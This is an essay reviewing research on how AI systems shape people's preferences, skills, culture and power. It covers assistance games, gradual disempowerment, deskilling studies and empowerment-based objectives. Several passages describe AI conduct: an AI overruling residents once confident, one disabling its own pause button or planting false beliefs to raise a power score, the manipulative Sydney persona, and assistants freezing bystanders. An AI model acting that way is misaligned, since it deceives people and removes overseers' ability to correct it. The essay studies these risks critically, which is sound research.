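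Carroll and colleagues show how the initial standard can go wrong with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he is.

Bob's case shows the problem with the real-time standard. He doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. An AI that looks more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come closest to this standard, according to Carroll and colleagues. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the final standard, because people rate an answer after it may have influenced them.

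The final standard has a further problem in the river town. It scores the AI's plan and the balanced plan each by the preferences of the people who would live under it. If people under the balanced plan keep their old preferences, that plan wins by 4.16 to 3.11. But if the weights of residents under the AI's plan are all multiplied by the same number so that they again add up to 3, the AI's plan scores 4.24 and wins, even though no one's preferences have changed. The standard needs a common scale for people with different preferences, and the preferences alone don't provide one.

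With the rescaled weights, the result under the real-time standard also depends on how far ahead the AI looks. If residents take a year to adapt, the AI's plan scores 1.26 in that year and 4.24 in each later year, while the balanced plan scores 4.16 every year. The AI keeps the street lively if it adds up the scores over 38 years, but drains it if it adds them up over 39.

The unambiguous-improvement standard does better here because it rules out the AI's plan, which the old residents score at 1.26, compared with 1.39 for doing nothing. The balanced plan passes because both old and new residents prefer it to doing nothing. But the standard would also allow the AI to cut street life to 1.1 units, the amount the new residents like best, since the old residents would still prefer that to doing nothing. Somebody would have to choose between these plans. If preferences differed more widely, doing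 nothing might be the only option left. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight standards either permit influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be useful.

### Staying uncertain

Perhaps an AI could avoid these failures by never assuming it knows what people want. In an assistance game, a person and an AI share a goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has to learn it from what she does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains why such an AI may have a reason to let her switch it off. If it treats her decision to stop it as evidence about what she wants, keeping the switch working helps it pursue the shared goal.

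Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that moving the market would be worth 10 to the residents and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the AI asks first, and residents always judge correctly, it moves the market only in the good case, which raises the expected value to 6, so it should ask.

But residents make mistakes. If they judge correctly with probability r, and the AI thinks the move is good with probability p, asking is worth 10(p + r − 1) and acting without asking is worth 10(2p − 1). The AI therefore does better by not asking whenever p is greater than r. If residents are right 90% of the time, an AI that is 95% sure the move is good has no reason to ask. The AI's uncertainty protects people's control only while it trusts its own judgement less than theirs, and a very capable AI might soon trust its own more on many questions.

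*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that an AI can be uncertain about which utility function people have while still assuming they have one. If some values can't be measured on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought, then no such function exists for the AI to learn. An AI that kept asking residents how much quiet they would give up for the market would get answers, but those answers might come from how it phrased the question.

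### Asking again and again

Residents could update the AI's objective as the town changes instead of fixing it once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if people always tell the AI to improve the features with the highest sensitivity. In the town, residents would choose air and quiet at the start and stop the AI when each good had four units. The AI must also work slowly enough for people to react, let them change its objective, and destroy things only when it uses the freed resources to improve the features in its objective. If it can destroy things for almost no gain, the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once.

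In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how well a person and an assistant can learn to work together over many rounds. The person's preference may change every round, and the assistant sees her actions but not her preference. They found learning rules whose average reward eventually approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false.

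The guarantee allows preferences to change, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that learning can fail permanently when an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. With three possible preferences and only two signals for communicating them, the pair can lose at least a sixth of a point per round, where a perfect round earns one point. Neither result covers residents who adapt to their street, because they respond to what the AI does but don't try to defeat it.

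Even perfect answers might not be enough. If residents give street life a weight of w, they will ask for 12w/(2 + w) units of it, which is 4 when w is 1, 2.4 when w is 0.5 and about 1.1 when w is 0.2. Better entertainment at home might lower w a little. The AI would then reduce street life as residents asked, fewer people would grow up enjoying it, and w would fall again, so the street would empty out even though every answer was honest. The residents might be entitled to make that change, but it would be hard to tell how much of it was their own doing.

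### Optimizing less

An AI could also stop before it reached the best score. In the first table, the town makes all its gains before the AI takes anything from the street, and even a plan that takes half the street's units leaves welfare at 3.91. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this that they call Goldilocks' Law. However little people tell an AI about their preferences, some proxy combined with some degree of restraint does better than acting without any information, provided that some uninformed choices are better than others. The theorem doesn't specify how much restraint is needed, and a restrained AI gives up some of the benefits that made people want a capable one.

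A simpler rule is to leave everything outside the objective unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the AI's gains under this rule are real gains. In the river town, the rule happens to lead to the best plan. If the street had started with six units and only four had been unused, the AI would have stopped at three units each of air and quiet, with a welfare of 3.99 instead of 4.16. That loss is small compared with the disaster the rule avoids. But the AI has to recognize what to leave alone, and the list of things people value without mentioning them is probably very long.

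*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that the present state of the world contains information about human preferences, because people have spent a long time changing it to suit themselves. People also evolved to suit some of their surroundings, such as the oxygen in the air. The paper defines a catastrophe by how far an AI undoes benefits like these. By that standard, a fall in the town's welfare from 1.39 to 1.26 is harmful but minor, while cutting street life to 0.01 units, which would lower welfare to about −1, is much more serious.

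This is a good reason for an AI to be slow to dismantle a market that earlier residents built and later ones kept. But earlier residents also left behind the polluted well, so the AI can't assume people wanted everything it finds.

### Skills that the AI changes

The calculation about asking residents treated their judgement as fixed. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticize AI research for treating human thinking and skills as a "fixed distribution". What people learn and practise depends partly on the AI systems around them, so each system helps shape the abilities people bring to the next one. Measuring how well people and AI perform together can miss this, because their combined performance may rise while people's own skills decline.

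Suppose residents of the river town judge proposals correctly 90% of the time because they have practice running their town. An AI that is 95% sure of its plans begins to act without asking them. After some years without practice, the residents are right only 70% of the time, so the AI now has a reason to overrule them whenever it is more than 70% sure. At each step the AI acts on an accurate estimate of the residents' reliability, but its own decisions have made them less reliable.

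Trivedi and colleagues also describe "self-undermining" optimization, in which changes that improve an AI's results on past data worsen its results in use because people respond to them. The levee that encourages people to build closer to the river follows the same pattern. The paper's proof assumes that people's responses harm the AI's performance enough to outweigh the direct gain. Responses can also help, as when pupils learn from a good tutor, so the proof shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

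Trivedi and colleagues doubt that even a capable AI could predict how people will adapt, because a powerful AI creates situations with no precedent and because people may change their behaviour once they know about a prediction. Those obstacles are real, but a better forecaster could probably overcome some of them, and an AI could learn a good deal by watching one town before it changed the next. Their stronger argument, which resembles Estlund's point about experts, is that people need to be able to challenge decisions that affect them, however accurate the forecasts behind those decisions.

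That ability also takes practice. If the AI will need sound answers from the town in twenty years, it has to let residents make enough real decisions now, including some that it could make better than they can.

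## How are AI systems already changing the human environment?

Practice can keep people able to judge a plan, but others can still ignore them. In Nepal, farmers at the far end of a canal had a say partly because the farmers upstream needed their help after each year's floods. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole societies work in a similar way, and that AI could make people's help unnecessary. But millions of people also use AI to do things they couldn't do before. So present systems may increase people's power over their surroundings in some ways and reduce it in others.

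### Being needed

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They also have influence simply because the systems can't run without them.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. A café sells coffee to people who can pay for it, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work, wages shrink, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

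States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That need has given even autocratic rulers a reason to educate people, and it means soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded state to today's "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Culture has also depended on people, so a custom that ruined its community usually died out with it. If AI systems could spread an ideology by themselves, it could outlast the communities it ruined.

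This can happen without any AI seeking power or disobeying anyone. Companies and governments adopt AI because it works better, and those that refuse fall behind. People might grow richer for a time, living on investments or state payments while controlling less and less of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

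This argument is a prediction, since nobody has observed a society in which AI has replaced most human work. It also seems to understate how long political rights can outlast economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But political rights depend on judges, officials and police to uphold them, and AI could replace many of these people too.

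A government could tax AI profits and share them out, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them. That is a real danger, although if voters won the payment early and wrote it into a constitution, it would be harder to take away than one that ministers could change each year.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe with almost no opposition. In his view, they treat technology as the main cause of events and include only feedback loops that make matters worse. Real people interpret what is happening, organize against it and sometimes reverse it. They may also act on what they expect, as customers who fear a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks serious conflict could break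 out before AI can do what people fear.

He is right that the argument needs to account for resistance, and the dispute over handover shows that people are already objecting. But strikes and mass refusals work because somebody needs the people who take part. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the direction of change, resistance is most likely to succeed while AI still can't do most people's jobs.

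### Skill after AI assistance

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at several centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

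Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on AI. But the study was observational and compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could also have lowered the rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for similar reasons in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

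A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
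| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors did better with AI but returned to about their old level without it. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. Most doctors did only about 100 colonoscopies with AI before losing access to it, which may be too few for their habits to change.

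Even a real loss of skill might not harm patients. Sánchez cites two randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 14 and 9 percentage points. If doctors lost 6 points whenever they worked without AI, they would still find more adenomas overall than before they had it, as long as they used it for more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. That calculation mixes results from different hospitals, and much of the 14-point gain came from small adenomas. It still suggests that the main drawback of losing the skill would be dependence on whoever supplies the AI.

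Residents of a town don't need to remember how to lay pipes as long as they can still judge the planner. Sánchez also describes a trial in which doctors who could consult the AI model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, doctors who couldn't scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. A hospital that saw those scores might stop asking its doctors, even though it would need them to catch the model's mistakes.

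### Handing over personal decisions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between losing a skill and losing power. Somebody who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants. A person is disempowered, in the paper's sense, when she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

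Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked mainly for potential rather than actual disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or does next. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

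With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. In some conversations, people asked what to write to a partner and seemed to send Claude's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one summary of such cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me". In 0.018% of conversations, there were clear signs that people had done something they regretted or that went against their values. The true rate is probably higher, because few people return to tell a chatbot they regret taking its advice.

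Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. An AI trained to win such ratings could therefore learn to take over more of people's decisions. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may sometimes want to defer, as they do with a doctor. Among rated conversations, the share with this potential for disempowerment seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of person who leaves ratings may also have changed.

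### Feeling capable and having influence

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily AI users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in spring 2025, using diaries, interviews, and observation at home and at work. Participants most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. A flight attendant used it to learn enough to become a DJ, and a parent in Singapore used it to learn enough about autism to judge whether clinicians were competent.

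These gains mattered more to many participants than mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had earlier helped her leave a religious cult. People with unstable lives reported the largest gains, so AI may be giving some of them help they can't get elsewhere.

The researchers chose people who already used AI heavily and had no comparison group, so their study shows how these users understand their own lives but can't establish that AI caused the changes. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI products.

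People who worked better beside a noise button they never used showed that feeling capable is different from having influence. Sometimes it is easy to check whether someone had influence. One participant photographed a broken door, learned the name of the part he needed and fixed it, and anyone can see whether the door now closes. Another participant believed that AI had improved her emails and so earned her more respect and pay, which is harder to check. Some gains also disappear when everyone makes them. If all the applicants for a job use AI to polish their letters, the employer still hires only one.

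Participants reported fewer gains in dealing with institutions than in completing tasks, thinking or managing their feelings. A German actor described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. A resident of the river town could similarly run her business and household better than before but have no more say over the levee.

AI can also help people act together. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note that image generators can produce hundreds of versions of an avocado-shaped chair in seconds. Residents could use the same tools to picture several designs for a main street before voting on one, without waiting for an architect. They also describe a model of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In the model, AI delegates learned how absent residents tended to vote and voted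 on their behalf. This spread influence more evenly and produced results close to those of a full turnout.

That was a theoretical model, and a real delegate might misjudge an absent resident who had changed her mind. People also may not want a delegate. In experiments that Han and colleagues review, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. They succeeded more often when members delegated their moves to programmed agents, yet most participants said afterwards that they would rather make their own moves. Unequal payouts may explain this preference, but it also fits the betting experiments, in which people gave up money to keep control.

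### Are people's ideas becoming more alike?

AI can improve each person's work while making everybody's work more similar. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which ChatGPT helped people write more creative stories, but the stories as a group became less diverse. Researchers also found a loss of diversity when people used AI for collaborative writing and brainstorming. This can happen when AI gives many people much the same suggestion, even if it is new to each of them.

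A more recent experiment suggests that AI's effect on variety depends greatly on the stage at which people use it. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English speakers made up metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI refining their own ideas. Non-native speakers contributed more variety. AI-generated ideas reduced variety in both groups, and the non-native speakers' advantage was no longer detectable. Using AI only for refinement preserved both the variety and the advantage.

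The researchers then asked AI models to imitate the participants, using details of their backgrounds. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, and making the models more random added variety only by producing garbled text. A planner that tested a market on simulated residents could therefore miss some unusual uses that real residents would find for it.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found a similar pattern in student essays. Their quality rose while their structure became more alike, in some respects more than others, but a different prompt to the same model could make the essays more diverse instead. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several specialized assistants might expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one general assistant would, but might also distract them.

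The metaphor experiment suggests that twenty towns could ask one model for advice and still keep most of their differences, if each brought its own plan and asked only whether its drainage would be adequate. But writing a metaphor or an essay is a much smaller project than planning a town. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) also points out that most experiments leave a person in charge of the whole task, whereas in some writing AI now runs most of the steps and a person contributes at only one.

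### Producer, filter and conversation partner

Children inherit stories, manners and beliefs as part of their surroundings, and until recently people did nearly all the work of passing these on. AI now does some of this work in three roles, which Sahoo (2026) describes in *Memetic Capture* as ways of displacing people. It produces songs, pictures and articles, filters what people see, for example by recommending videos, and talks with people as a tutor, companion or therapist. Sahoo considers the last role the most profound, because people form and revise their values partly by talking to each other.

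The roles can reinforce one another. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and this material entered the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. People influence AI in return by choosing which models to use and rating their answers, much as organism and environment influence each other in Lewontin's equations.

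AI can also enrich a culture. When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made a move that it estimated a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes how human players' moves later became both more novel and better. But Go has a clear winner, so players could quickly find out whether a strange new move worked. The paper also cites experiments in which people's small errors of judgement grew into larger biases as they interacted with AI, and they did not notice that the AI had contributed to the change.

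Sahoo argues that people may be unable to recognize a harmful cultural change, much as the river town's residents came to approve of their empty street. The argument is hard to test, because Sahoo would expect people to be satisfied whether or not they had lost something. He proposes tracking measures that don't depend on people's approval, such as how much widely seen work people create and how much of their conversation is with other people. These could show how fast AI's role is growing, but not whether anyone is worse off.

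### Can anybody steer a culture?

Guilbeault and colleagues argue that attempts to engineer culture through AI "may be fundamentally limited" because a model that is good at describing what people think is also a good tool for changing it. When a pollster identifies a new group of voters, campaigns write messages for that group, the messages change its opinions, and the pollster's description goes out of date. AI systems now both measure opinions and write, recommend and persuade on a huge scale. Guilbeault and colleagues therefore expect forecasts of a culture's future to become less reliable as descriptions of the culture become more precise. They playfully call this an uncertainty principle, after Heisenberg's in physics.

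A forecaster can sometimes allow for its own influence on what it predicts. Suppose an AI announces that a share p of residents will visit the market on Saturday, and some people stay away to avoid the crowd, so the share who come is 0.8 − 0.5p. If the AI forecasts 50%, then 55% will come, but a forecast of about 53% will be correct. To find that number, the AI has to know how people respond to forecasts. It's plausible that it could know this for one Saturday, but much less plausible over twenty years, because other AI systems will be influencing the same people and their responses will change.

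Guilbeault and colleagues accept that prediction still works within limited periods. It also seems possible to influence some broad features of a culture. In the metaphor experiment, the choice between generating ideas and refining them changed how varied the results were, though nobody could have chosen which metaphors would appear. The argument is therefore convincing as a case against detailed long-term control, but weaker as a case against any influence at all.

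This is a bigger problem for policy A. If the AI moves the market because it expects friendships to be stronger in twenty years, it is relying on the kind of forecast that Guilbeault and colleagues doubt most.

Policy B also loses something, because residents can vote to keep the stalls on the main street but not the habits that made it lively. If teenagers prefer to spend their evenings with AI companions, the market may survive mainly as a place for their grandparents. Rules meant to protect the old habits could also have unintended effects. Guilbeault and colleagues warn, for example, that AI moderation meant to reduce harmful conflict may also remove disagreements that lead to new ideas.

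Still, the residents can govern themselves without a twenty-year forecast. They can try something, see what happens and change it. But that only works if they notice what has changed and care about it, and teenagers who have never haggled at a stall may not see anything to restore.

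## Can protecting human agency be made an AI's objective?

Residents may not notice when they lose influence over their town, so some researchers want the AI to track that influence for them. The AI would aim to keep people able to do many different things, rather than aiming for clean air or contented residents. That requires a way to measure what people are able to do.

### Measuring influence in bits

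The best-known measure is empowerment. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about its later state:

E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that follows, and I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, which is the average number of bits that seeing the state reveals about the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose among the available actions.

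Suppose a resident at a crossroads can take any of four roads, each of which reliably leads to a different place. Anyone who sees where she ends up can tell which road she took, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two roads lead to the same square, she can reach only three places, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. She reaches that maximum by going to each place a third of the time. If all four roads lead to the square, her empowerment is zero.

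Unreliable actions also lower the figure. Two actions that always have different results give 1 bit, but if each produces the other's result 10% of the time, they give about 0.53 bits.

The definition of empowerment doesn't mention goals, which makes it attractive for an assistant that doesn't know what a person wants. An assistant that guesses a person's goal may help her towards the wrong one, so Yuqing Du and colleagues designed one in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020) that tries to increase her control over what happens next. Because empowerment is hard to compute, they instead measured how widely the final states would vary if she acted at random. They tested the method with people steering a simulated spacecraft.

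*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing software. A coding assistant usually suggests how the program should continue, and a long suggestion can make design choices that the programmer wanted to make herself. The method trains the assistant to suggest only predictable text, stopping before the combined probability of the whole suggestion, as estimated by another AI model, falls below a threshold. If each word is 95% predictable and the threshold is 50%, the assistant writes 13 words and leaves the next step to her. This division of labour is sensible for routine code, though an unusual programmer might not want the predictable version.

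### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on goals instead of states. The AI doesn't try to learn which goals a person actually has. It considers a wide range of goals she might have and estimates V(g), the probability that she would achieve goal g if she pursued it. The estimate allows for her mistakes, her habits and what she expects other people to do. Her power, in bits, is

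W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where the sum is over all the possible goals. If she can choose among four goals and achieve any of them for certain, W is 2 bits, the same as in the crossroads example. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results, gives log₂(4 × ¼), or zero.

Because the measure allows for mistakes, the AI has a reason not to overwhelm people with options. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how accurately someone chooses. For a person with a β of 2, that is about six options. The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. In one simple case, where a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks twice.

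To combine many people's power, the AI converts each person's W back into an effective number of options, X = 2^W, and tries to keep the sum of 1/X small. This gives most weight to people with few options. If a resident with 20 options loses one, the AI has to compensate by giving at least two more to another resident with 20, or at least five more to a resident with 40. Heitzig and Potham chose the rule partly to protect a person's last choice. If two people have two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them is left with a single option, her share rises to 1, so the total exceeds 1 no matter how many options the other person gains.

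That protection can fail when several people gain at once. If three people have two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5. If the AI leaves one person with a single option and gives the other two eight each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. An AI following this rule could therefore leave a stallholder with only one option if enough of her neighbours benefited.

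The test of the proposal was a very small simulation in which a robot tried to increase a person's power without knowing where she wanted to go. She stood behind a locked door in a grid of squares. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that a robot can learn helpful behaviour from this objective without guessing the person's goal. But the simulation included only one person, so it couldn't test the rule for sharing power.

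*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the formula a stronger justification by deriving much of it from stated principles. For example, one principle requires that a person's power in two unrelated situations add up, which leads to the logarithm. Another requires that adding an all-powerful person to a society leave its total score unchanged. As a result, strengthening a ruler while everyone else stays weak raises the total, but only up to a limit that depends on how weak the others are. Heitzig and Potham leave larger experiments to a companion paper.

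### Penalties for side effects

An older way to protect people's options is to give an AI an ordinary task and subtract points for side effects. One such penalty, relative reachability, penalizes the AI for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. If a robot breaks a vase while crossing a room, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, so the penalty gives it a reason to walk around the vase. Another, attainable utility preservation, penalizes the AI for changing its own ability to pursue a set of other goals.

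These penalties discourage damage but give the AI little reason to help beyond its task. A robot with a side-effect penalty and no task would leave the locked door shut, but one that maximized human power would open it.

The penalties can also miss a loss of control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that a state can remain reachable even though a person's own actions no longer affect whether it happens. Suppose an AI moves the river town's market between the main street and the hall as it sees fit. Both locations remain possible, so a measure of reachability needn't change. But the residents' votes no longer affect the location, so their empowerment over it is zero.

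### Lamps, streets and other options

Empowerment doesn't distinguish important choices from trivial ones. Suppose the AI can give a resident one of two control panels. The first turns ten decorative lamps on or off independently, which allows 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits of empowerment. The second lets her choose among eight plans for the main street, which is 3 bits. An AI that maximized her empowerment would give her the lamp panel.

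*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the other panel would let a person achieve every goal she might have. It also proves that power over goals guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but not the reverse. If a person can reliably achieve whichever goal she has, her actions reveal that goal, so they must carry at least enough information to identify it.

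Counting goals solves the lamp problem only if somebody chooses the right goals. The street panel scores higher if the list contains just the eight street plans, but the lamps score higher again if every pattern of lamps is a separate goal. One of Heitzig and Potham's principles is that power depends only on how achievable the goals are, not on what they are. So an AI could close the market where the widower buys his daily onion, open a few bus routes, and calculate that he has gained power.

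Heitzig and Potham say that Sen's work on capabilities inspired their measure, but Sen counts opportunities that a person has reason to value, while they count any condition a person might want. They have good reasons for this, because people's real goals change and are hard to infer, and it is difficult to draw up a list of basic capabilities. But it leaves the AI with no way to distinguish important opportunities, such as access to a market, from trivial ones, such as control of a lamp.

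Some options are harmful. Closing a poisoned well removes the option of drinking from it, but people who stay healthy can do more later, so an AI that looked far enough ahead would probably still close or clean the well. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to give people dangerous tools only when it thinks they are very unlikely to hurt themselves. An AI that underestimated residents' judgement might therefore withhold a lot from them to protect their future power.

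### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI that empowers one person can take power from somebody else. Yang and colleagues tested this in 400 randomly generated layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid. Each layout had a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. Some assistants maximized the user's empowerment, and others inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The researchers measured whether the bystander's actions had less influence over the next three steps than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

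| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander unintentionally. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the bystander there because freeing it did nothing for the user.

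The results favour empowerment over goal inference once the assistant is powerful. In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander, perhaps because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. In the first two rows, the difference between the two objectives could be due to chance. These were simulated agents on tiny grids, and the bystanders couldn't learn to avoid the assistant or complain about it. The percentages also don't show how much influence each bystander lost.

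To address this, Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the bystander had previously lost influence, the bystander gained influence in 52%, with no significant change in the rest. But the user achieved fewer goals, and someone had to decide to count the two people equally. An AI for a whole town would also need to know what every resident could do, which could require a lot of surveillance.

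### Changing people to raise the score

An AI that aims to satisfy people can succeed by making them want less. Heitzig and Potham's objective largely avoids this problem because it counts the goals people might have, whatever they want now. If the widower stopped missing the market, his score wouldn't rise.

Other measures of empowerment are less safe in this respect. Yang and colleagues make the calculation easier by dropping the maximum from the definition and using the information in what a person actually does. Somebody who always takes the same road from the crossroads has zero bits by that measure, even if the other three roads are open to her. An AI could raise her score by disrupting her habits so that she takes a different road each day for no reason.

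Heitzig and Potham's AI would have a reason to make people better at choosing, because people have more power when they make fewer mistakes. This is one of the proposal's best features. If practice keeps residents good at judging plans, the AI has a reason to let them practise. But it could also have a reason to mislead them. Suppose residents won't turn out to strengthen the levee because each expects the others to stay at home. If the AI falsely told everyone that their neighbours had already agreed to come, they might all turn up and save the town. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might create such false beliefs and suggest adding a penalty for doing so.

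They also report that the AI might disable its own pause button if it believed it greatly empowered people. They say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's total power. But these effects are surely undesirable if the objective is meant to protect human control, since people most need to be able to pause an AI when it overestimates its own usefulness.

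### Does this escape the specification problem?

Under this proposal, the AI no longer has to know what people want. But its designers still have to specify which goals count, whose power matters, how far ahead to look, and how people behave. The AI will also optimize its own estimates of people's power, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but false picture of the world in which people seem more capable than they are.

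The errors may do less damage than leaving street life out of a welfare score did. Health, money, skills and open roads help with so many goals that an AI protecting a long list of goals will also protect many that nobody listed. A goal that depends on something unusual, such as a crowd of regulars at a market, gets less of this protection.

Heitzig and Potham don't assume their measure is complete. Their robot maximizes it "softly", meaning it usually picks better actions but doesn't always pick the best one. With their settings, if one action has half the expected loss of another, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose it. This limits how strongly the robot exploits any mistake in the measure, but it would still be very likely to choose an action that scored far better than the alternatives because of such a mistake.

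### When an AI does what people intend

Many AI developers aim instead for an AI that does what people intend. Catalin Mitelut and colleagues argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that even an AI that did this perfectly would gradually leave people with fewer choices, because their intentions change as they interact with it.

They illustrate this with a simulation. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run, although their values drift at random. An AI that knows these values perfectly suggests the best action at each step and makes it slightly more valuable, with a push only 1/200 as strong as the random drift. After 10,000 steps, the person almost always chooses the same action. She also earns more reward than she would have without the AI, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem.

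A weak push can have a large effect because random changes mostly cancel out, while pushes in one direction add up. Over 10,000 random steps of size 1, the typical net change is about 100. If the AI also pushes by 0.005 in the same direction at every step, its pushes add up to 50.

The simulation shows that choices can narrow without bad intentions, but this result depends on an AI that changes the value of whatever it recommends. The simulated person also gets nothing from variety and never resists. Choices might not narrow in a town with several competing advisers.

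A commenter on the online summary of the argument objected that people value having options, so an AI that understood human values would preserve those options. The summary's author replied that agency needs a separate, higher priority, because an AI will otherwise trade it away for values that are easier to satisfy. The paper therefore proposes an AI that maximizes reward but incurs a separate penalty whenever someone loses the ability to pursue a goal.

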